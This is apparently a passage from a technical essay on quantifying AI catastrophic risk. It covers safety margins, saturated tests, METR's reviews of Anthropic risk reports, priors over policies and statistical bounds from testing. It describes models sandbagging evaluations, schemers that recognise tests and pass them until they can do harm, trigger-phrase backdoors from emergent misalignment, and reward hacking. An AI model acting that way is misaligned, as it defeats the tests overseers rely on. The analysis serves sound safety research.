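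The code also calls for signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The developer chooses the size of the margin.

### How large a margin

Suppose that apprentices solve 60 per cent of the exercises in a cyber test, and the author treats that score as the danger line. Attackers will probably get more out of the model than the testers did, because they will have another year of better prompts and tools. The author's best guess is 10 points more, and the uncertainty around it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The fourth column below adds a 2 per cent chance that the model deliberately scored 50 points below its ability.

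| Margin | Highest score that passes | Chance that a model which only just passes is really over the line | The same chance, allowing for sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 50% | 51% |
| 20 points | 40 | 11% | 12% |
| 30 points | 30 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 40 points | 20 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A margin equal to the author's best guess is too small half the time. Raising it from 10 points to 30 removes most of the ordinary error, but also rules out every model that scores between 30 and 50. Most of those models would have been harmless in this respect. Their developers would have to withhold them or add safeguards, because the argument still covers many behaviours that the models can't produce.

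Raising the margin from 30 points to 40 helps very little if the model might be sandbagging, because a model that hides 50 points gets past both. Better elicitation helps more. If fine-tuning exposed nineteen sandbaggers out of twenty, the 2 per cent would fall to 0.1 per cent, and a margin of 30 points would leave a total chance of about 0.7 per cent without rejecting any additional honest models. A margin suits errors that are usually small and go in a known direction, but it protects poorly against a model that chooses how much to underperform.

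The small figures in the table also depend on the shape of the curve, which the author made up. Nobody has enough experience with frontier models to say how often attackers beat the testers by 30 points, so the curve could not support the one-in-ten-million objective mentioned earlier.

A margin for future progress also runs out sooner if AI speeds up research. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report's margin covered six months of progress at the historical rate and progress then doubled in speed, the margin would last three months.

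### When the tests run out

A test can also be too easy to give an upper bound on a model's ability. If a new graduate and a leading scientist would both score 95 per cent, a model's score of 95 per cent doesn't show which of them it resembles. Testers call such a test saturated.

By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially in AI, where rapid automation could upset the balance of power or bring more dangerous systems sooner. Its *Risk Report* from that month judged that the model was far from able to automate this work fully and put the risk at "very low".

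METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that, because the tests were saturated, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, so the margin was in effect three months.

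The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 0.1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would both have picked it, so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was below about 50 per cent. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent.

Five of the sixteen participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five, so the follow-up could only move the result toward the lowest answer. Four then settled on that answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet the report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to this in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well, because its experiments had found that software developers misjudge how much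 AI affects their work.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is good support for keeping a model in use, but it can't support the decision to release the model because it doesn't exist until after the release. METR published its review in May, about three months after Anthropic's report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

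METR's other main objection was to the threshold. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that partial automation could be just as dangerous. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. If a threshold is set too high, a model can fall well short of it and still cause the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent.

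By its August report, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

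In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seems to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

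The measurements are too rough to show whether the speed-up was below two. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by three times. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With errors this large, an estimate of 1.97 is no reason to think that the true figure is below two. To be fairly sure of acting before the speed-up reached two, Anthropic would have had to act on a much lower estimate, perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, and accept that it might be acting months too early.

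Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Tests of public models are also becoming less informative. METR's update on them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

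Missing an early warning threshold is less serious than missing the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The early threshold is meant to leave time to prepare, and a company that notices late loses some of that time. METR could therefore think that Anthropic's models had perhaps crossed the early warning threshold and still call the risk low.

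## Limiting the set by what training is likely to produce

A model that can cause a catastrophe may still have a policy that never does. To exclude dangerous policies because training is unlikely to produce them, an author needs a prior over policies, which is a probability for each policy that training might have produced, assigned before anyone tests the model. The table of policies A to E in the first section gave an illustrative prior. Researchers have tried to get real priors by counting the policies that fit the training data, favouring simple policies, measuring how many settings of a network's weights lead to each policy, and extrapolating from earlier models.

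### Counting the policies that fit

If a policy only has to answer yes or no in ten situations, and training fixes seven of the answers, eight possible policies fit, because each of the other three answers could be yes or no. Only one of the eight gives the answer the developer wants every time, so if all eight are equally likely, the chance of getting it is one in eight. With a hundred answers left open, the chance would be less than one in 10³⁰.

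The best-known use of such reasoning concerns scheming. Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which describes trained systems that search internally for whatever scores highest on an objective of their own. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith sets out a counting argument:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
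2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that wants to prove theorems forever and one that wants to run on every computer both have reason to please their trainers for now.
3. There are therefore more kinds of schemer that score well than kinds of non-schemer.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

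Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data. There are far more ways to memorise the training examples than to learn the real pattern, because a network that has only memorised them can do anything on other inputs. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer all 100 million that agree with the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these ways gets even half of the remaining sums right, yet the network learned to add.

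Researchers have deliberately trained networks to reach bad solutions, which were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that did well on new data, but ordinary training did not stop at them.

According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments go wrong by giving every possibility the same probability, because the answer then depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who counts schemers by their goals finds an enormous number of kinds, while someone who counts only "schemes" and "does not scheme" gets a 50 per cent probability of scheming.

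They also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. They expect training to produce a collection of habits, to which people may later attach a goal. Counting goals would make sense if a model instead had a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick something absurd, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever, rather than blackmail the hospital's managers.

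Some people who take scheming seriously agree that the strict count is weak. They reply that its failure in the case of memorisation shows only that training makes some policies more likely than others, not that the likely ones are safe. Training clearly tends to produce networks that continue the pattern in their examples, but a schemer might do that too, since it pursues the same goal during and after training and only its opportunities change. Another reply is that engineers spent years developing ways to stop networks from memorising, so their success is no reason to think scheming could be avoided without similar work.

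A model can also learn the wrong pattern in training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned skills that worked in new levels, but not the goal its trainers intended.

An author who excludes schemers from a safety argument has to show that their probability is small. If Belrose and Pope are right, counting goals gives no reason to expect a schemer, but refuting that argument doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. The hazy argument doesn't provide a usable probability either, since "substantial weight" could mean 5 per cent or 50.

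### Favouring simple policies

A common explanation for why networks don't just memorise is that training favours simple functions. One way to make this precise is to give each policy a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability.

Simplicity might favour schemers, because almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, will make a model behave well in training. But a schemer also needs the machinery to work out when to behave well. If the simpler goal saves 30 bits and the machinery takes 40, a schemer is about a thousand times less likely than a non-schemer, but if the machinery takes only 25, the schemer is 32 times more likely. Nobody can measure the length of a policy accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

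Belrose and Pope add that "simple" has no single meaning. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely policies short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely". They prefer to look at the functions that networks are observed to favour, which include those whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it was free to act. This is some evidence against scheming, but it is only a general tendency, and large models do learn to respond to small details when their training rewards it.

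### Measuring volume

A more direct method is to consider the weights. Suppose someone set a network's weights at random, kept the network only if it fitted the training data, and repeated this many times. Some policies would turn up far more often than others, because many more weight settings produce them. According to the volume hypothesis, these differences largely explain why networks work on new data. If ordinary training produces policies at about the same rates, the volume of weight settings that produce each policy could provide the prior.

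Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training and random sampling produce each function on small tasks. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. In one experiment they trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and treated two results as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. They then estimated how often random sampling would produce each labelling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

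The two methods agreed closely. A set of 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. The average error was 1.88 per cent with training and 1.61 per cent with random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that training behaves roughly like random sampling, with smaller differences that depend on details such as how many examples each step uses.

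That is strong evidence about what networks usually learn, but a safety argument depends on the exceptions. The other 2.3 per cent of training runs ended in labellings that never appeared in a million random draws. An author who used those draws as a prior would have given these outcomes a probability close to zero.

Later experiments disagreed about how good the match is. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew networks at random until one fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these did worse on new data than trained networks. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and found that typical networks were often as good as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied small networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, and used a method from physics to estimate how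 many settings reach each level of accuracy. These are their results for one network on handwritten digits:

| Training images | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but it was still there at 600 images. Some of these estimates took more than three weeks of computing for networks with around 150,000 weights.

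How well random sampling works also depends on the network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves two results about matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. Random sampling becomes no better than ignoring the training data as the network gets wider, but becomes perfect as it gets deeper. Large language models are both wide and deep, so the theorems don't establish which effect would dominate in them.

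Language models are too large for anyone to find a working one by drawing random weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained network, move its weights in various directions and measure how far they can go before its outputs change noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimate that random weights would land in that region with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000.

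Every particular network is extremely improbable, so the number alone is not worrying. The relevant comparison would be between the volume for dangerous policies and the volume for safe ones. The researchers did find a related difference, in that a network deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images occupied a smaller region than a normal one. They describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis and hope the method may one day help to detect scheming, but say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

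The method would have to be extremely precise to provide a prior. An error of one part in a million in the number of those 360 million zeros changes the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰. A policy can also occupy many separate regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes the related point that small regions can together have a large volume if there are enough of them, so measuring the region around one trained network may give a poor estimate of the total volume.

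### The worst case among probable hypotheses

An author who doesn't trust the exact probabilities can use them only to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and then assume the worst among those. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work this out for an idealised agent. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get for any sequence of actions. As observations come in, it updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, and at each step it does the following:

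1. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share β, such as 95 per cent.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts.
3. It picks the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, if every plan might earn nothing. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

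Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, including a catastrophe that nobody has thought to describe. The chance that the agent never causes this event for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares the true model with a pessimistic twin, which makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. If the twin starts out a thousandth as probable as the true model, c is 0.001.

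The proof depends on the twin staying in the set. Until the event happens, observations cannot distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at c. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far, because the chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin probably stays in the set for the agent's whole life. As long as it does, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

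But the share β has to be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be 99.99999 per cent for the theorem to guarantee a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the event. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the evidence raises w before the agent takes over. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

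The theorem assumes that the agent considers both the true world-model and the twin, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall to zero. It doesn't rule out the mentor causing the catastrophe. The calculation is also far too large for anyone to run this agent in a complicated world.

Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail appeared in the first section, use a slightly different threshold. They also rank hypotheses from most to least probable. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the current probabilities, the guardrail keeps the nth hypothesis when

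pₙ ≥ α × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

for a chosen number α between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses. The theorem says that if the true hypothesis has prior probability p\* and α is less than δ × p\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step. Whenever it is in the set, the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses kept is at least as high as the true chance.

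This follows from the same lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis never drops below δ × p\*, which is more than α. The sum in the rule is never more than 1, so the true hypothesis then always passes. The result holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees next. There can be infinitely many hypotheses as long as they can be put in a list, but the true one must be on the list with a probability above zero.

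The team also proves a simpler rule for independent observations. It takes the hypothesis for which probability multiplied by chance of harm is largest, and uses that hypothesis's chance of harm as the bound. The rule is only certain to work after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number.

### Applying the rule to the five policies

These theorems are about theories of the world, but "training produced policy D" can serve as a hypothesis in the same way. For the five policies in the first section, the threshold rule gives:

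| Policy | Probability | Running total | Kept if α is at most | Largest chance of harm if this is the last policy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

An α of 0.05 keeps A, B and C, the set that gave the lowest bound before. But the theorem's guarantee then doesn't hold if the real policy is D, because the rule has excluded D. If E is the real policy, the author needs an α below 0.0005 to be 95 per cent sure of keeping it. An α that small keeps all five policies at the start, so the worst case is 0.9 again.

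Evidence can then shrink the set. Suppose the model passes a batch of tests that A and B would always pass, C would pass nine times in ten, D would pass once in five and E once in a hundred. The probability of D falls to about 0.008 and that of E to about 0.0001. With an α of 0.01, both now fall outside the set under the rule. Adding the excluded probability to the largest chance of harm among A, B and C gives a bound of about 0.019, compared with 0.06 before the tests.

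Now suppose that E is a schemer that recognises tests and always passes them. Its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0104, because some of the other policies would sometimes have failed. The rule drops D but keeps E, so the worst case goes back up to 0.9. As with Cohen and Hutter's twin, evidence can't distinguish between two hypotheses as long as they predict the same observations. Only a low prior can exclude a policy that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to do harm, and an author who wants to exclude it has to justify that prior by arguing about training.

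Another difficulty with using such a rule to approve individual actions is that the small risks of many approved actions add up. Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone could use the rule on a real system. For example, a neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent could learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### A prior based on earlier models

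In the "Prior expectations" section of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defends the first step of its argument, that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Coherent here means that the model would pursue the goals across many different situations and hide them. Anthropic offers three kinds of support for this claim, but it doesn't use counts or volumes or give a probability.

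Anthropic's main reason for thinking Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be coherently misaligned is its experience with earlier models. Customers and Anthropic's own staff had used those models very widely, including Opus 4.5, and researchers had looked hard for misaligned goals in them. Anthropic says it would probably have seen warning signs if any of these models had been coherently misaligned. It considers Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 for this evidence to apply to it too.

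The company also considers its reinforcement learning tasks too narrow to directly encourage a model to seek power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training environment and rate from 0 to 100 how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment scored above 18, though the check failed to run on a few.

Finally, Anthropic had tried to create misaligned models for research, and found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce coherent or subtle ones. Models it had trained to lie usually admitted it when pressed.

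Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can use this reasoning to show in advance that all its future models will be safe. For example, someone could poison the training data and change a model's goals without changing its ability. A model could also follow a strategy of doing nothing suspicious for many months after release, although the company thinks such a strategy is very unlikely to develop without earlier failures. The report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, such as a new model trained on at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes.

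METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the claim about prior expectations and judges the reasoning sufficient overall, but disputes two parts of it. METR had seen confidential details of how training changed since Opus 4.5 and had measured both models' abilities. It thought the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It also took clearly misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 in tests as weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals.

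METR learned in private correspondence that the scan of training environments had failed for 4 per cent of them. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those, which largely satisfied METR. METR was less satisfied with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It marked itself "uncertain" about this claim, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use without a major incident.

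Even a perfect record with earlier models would support only a modest prior. If twenty models trained in the same way had all been benign, the chance that the next one is not could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation assumes that someone would have noticed a bad model. Getting much below 14 per cent requires an argument about why training produces benign models, which the other two kinds of support are meant to provide.

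### Emergent misalignment

A surprising result from 2025 shows how such an argument can fail. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a few thousand examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

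The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned models did not become broadly misaligned, though they learned to write the same kind of code. In another version, the models wrote flawed code and were misaligned only when a trigger phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

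Writing insecure code is a narrow task that doesn't reward seeking power, so it would probably have scored low on the questions Anthropic used to scan its training environments for tasks that directly encourage dangerous goals. Emergent misalignment, however, comes from how a model generalises from a task that seems to have little to do with such goals.

Anthropic knew about this danger when it wrote the report. In its own research, it had found a version that began with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Anthropic named this in the report as the main way it could foresee dangerous coherent goals emerging in the near future. To prevent it, the company used inoculation prompting in its highest-risk training, telling the model that the shortcut is allowed so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. The company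 reported that Opus 4.6 showed behaviour related to reward hacking no more often than earlier models, except for some over-eager actions when operating a computer through its screen.

The misaligned models in Anthropic's experiments behaved badly in some settings and not in others, and Betley and colleagues' models were also inconsistent. Anthropic takes this as evidence that training rarely produces a coherent hidden goal. That seems fair, but it doesn't help against a model that is dangerous only in certain situations, and Anthropic already considers its case weaker there. It also recognises that a little fine-tuning can significantly change a model's alignment, and expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need at least part of the assessment again.

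Before 2025, few people listing the policies that such fine-tuning might produce would have included one that writes insecure code and seeks to enslave humanity. A policy missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, so neither theorem offers any protection. An author can allow for unlisted policies by increasing the excluded probability. But to meet the one-in-ten-million objective, the author would have to claim that surprises like this almost never happen.

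## Limiting the set by what testers have found

Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody had listed, as they did with emergent misalignment. Testers also examine the developer's actual model, so an author who relies on their results doesn't need a prior over policies. The author can exclude behaviours that testers looked for and did not find, or at least put an upper bound on how often they occur.

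How far the results support limiting the set this way depends on how the testers chose their cases. In random sampling, they draw cases as real use will produce them, for example by picking 10,000 customer requests at random. The share that goes wrong is then an estimate of the share that will go wrong in use, with a calculable margin of error. In a directed search, testers look for failures. Each one they find shows that such failures exist, but the number they find depends on their skill and patience as well as on the model. A red team that finds 40 failures in a month has therefore not shown how many remain.

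### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses, and testers try n independent cases without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, all n trials would be clean less than one time in twenty.

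With 10,000 clean tests, the rule puts the failure rate below 0.0003. If people then use the model a billion times, that record is compatible with up to 300,000 failures. Lowering that limit to three would take a billion clean tests.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the rate. For 99.99999 per cent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes about 16, so the same 10,000 tests would still put the rate below 0.16 per cent. In practice, other errors matter far more than the last few decimal places of confidence. Testers who write 100 versions of each of 100 questions may learn little more than they would from 100 trials. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

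Engineers of flight-control software met this problem decades ago. They usually aim for no more than about one failure that could destroy an airliner per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for ten thousand computers running in parallel. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that no statistical method avoids testing on this scale. Installing several separately written programs doesn't avoid this testing either, because experiments cannot show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

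Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by another route. If someone treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the next s hours will also be free of failures is

t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of running another thousand without one. By the same formula, a model that has completed a million conversations without a serious failure has a 50 per cent chance of completing another million without one, and a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a billion more. The expert in Bishop and colleagues' example could conclude much more from fifty failure-free demands, but only because the expert was already 99 per cent confident that the failure rate was low.

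### Sampling real conversations

Before a model is released, testers have no user requests to sample, but a developer with an earlier model in use can draw on that model's conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team then ran the same graders on real traffic from after the release to check the forecasts.

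When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model.

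The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rule of three does not account for such differences, so a limit based on this simulation could have given false assurance however many conversations the developer sampled.

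The forecasts also exclude corporate customers, programmers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. A safety argument based on the forecasts would need other evidence for those uses.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Failures that testers have not yet found are harder to deal with than known ones, which a developer can often fix or at least prepare for. Suppose testers examine 1,000 randomly chosen sessions with a coding agent and sort the failures into kinds, such as leaking a password or deleting a database. If twelve kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

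We can see why by treating each session in turn as if it were the latest. Its failure would have been new to the testers only if no other session showed the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 sessions. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The method estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything not yet in the sample.

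The estimate has a known margin of error. According to a theorem quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), N independent samples give an estimate within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true value, with probability at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 sessions and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the chance of a new kind of failure is below about 17 per cent. A million sessions would reduce the margin to half a percentage point. The theorem has to hold for every possible mix of failures, so the typical error is probably smaller.

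The estimate also depends on how testers sort the failures. If deleting a folder and deleting a database count as different kinds, more kinds will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. However testers sort the failures, the estimate gives the chance of a new kind of failure but not how bad it would be.

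A developer usually checks test results every few days and stops once they seem good enough, which makes it more likely that testing stops when the results are misleading. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of giving too low a bound, and the checks were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such bound in twenty checks. Li, Hays and colleagues also address this problem, with a method that produces a bound after every session. With high probability, all of these bounds hold at once, so the developer can stop at any point.

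The method tests each candidate value, say 1 per cent, with an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than that. The gambler wins a little on every session without a new kind of failure and loses much more on a session with one. If the true chance were 1 per cent or higher, the gambler could not expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the true chance is lower. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound, even one that made no correction for checking the results repeatedly.

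Both methods fail against an adversary because they assume that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a phrase makes the agent hand over passwords, and ordinary users type it once in a billion sessions. The phrase adds almost nothing to the chance of a new failure in ordinary use, so it should have almost no effect on a good estimate of that chance. But an attacker who discovers the phrase will type it every time. Li, Hays and colleagues' method can correct for a known difference between the test tasks and the real ones, but nobody knows in advance which tasks an attacker will choose.

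### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A test normally records only whether each reply was harmful, so it misses how likely a harmful reply was. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it has just refused may still have a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for every test request and use the highest values to predict what will happen among many more requests.

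Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p, the chance of a harmful answer, for each of perhaps 1,000 requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at least that high.
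4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line means that when the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest p shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a chance of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

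| Requests | Exponent | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the highest chance of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

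The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with useful instructions. The forecasts in that experiment were off by an average factor of 1.5.

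For a safety argument, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. An author who wants a bound that holds 95 per cent of the time would still have to add a large margin to each forecast.

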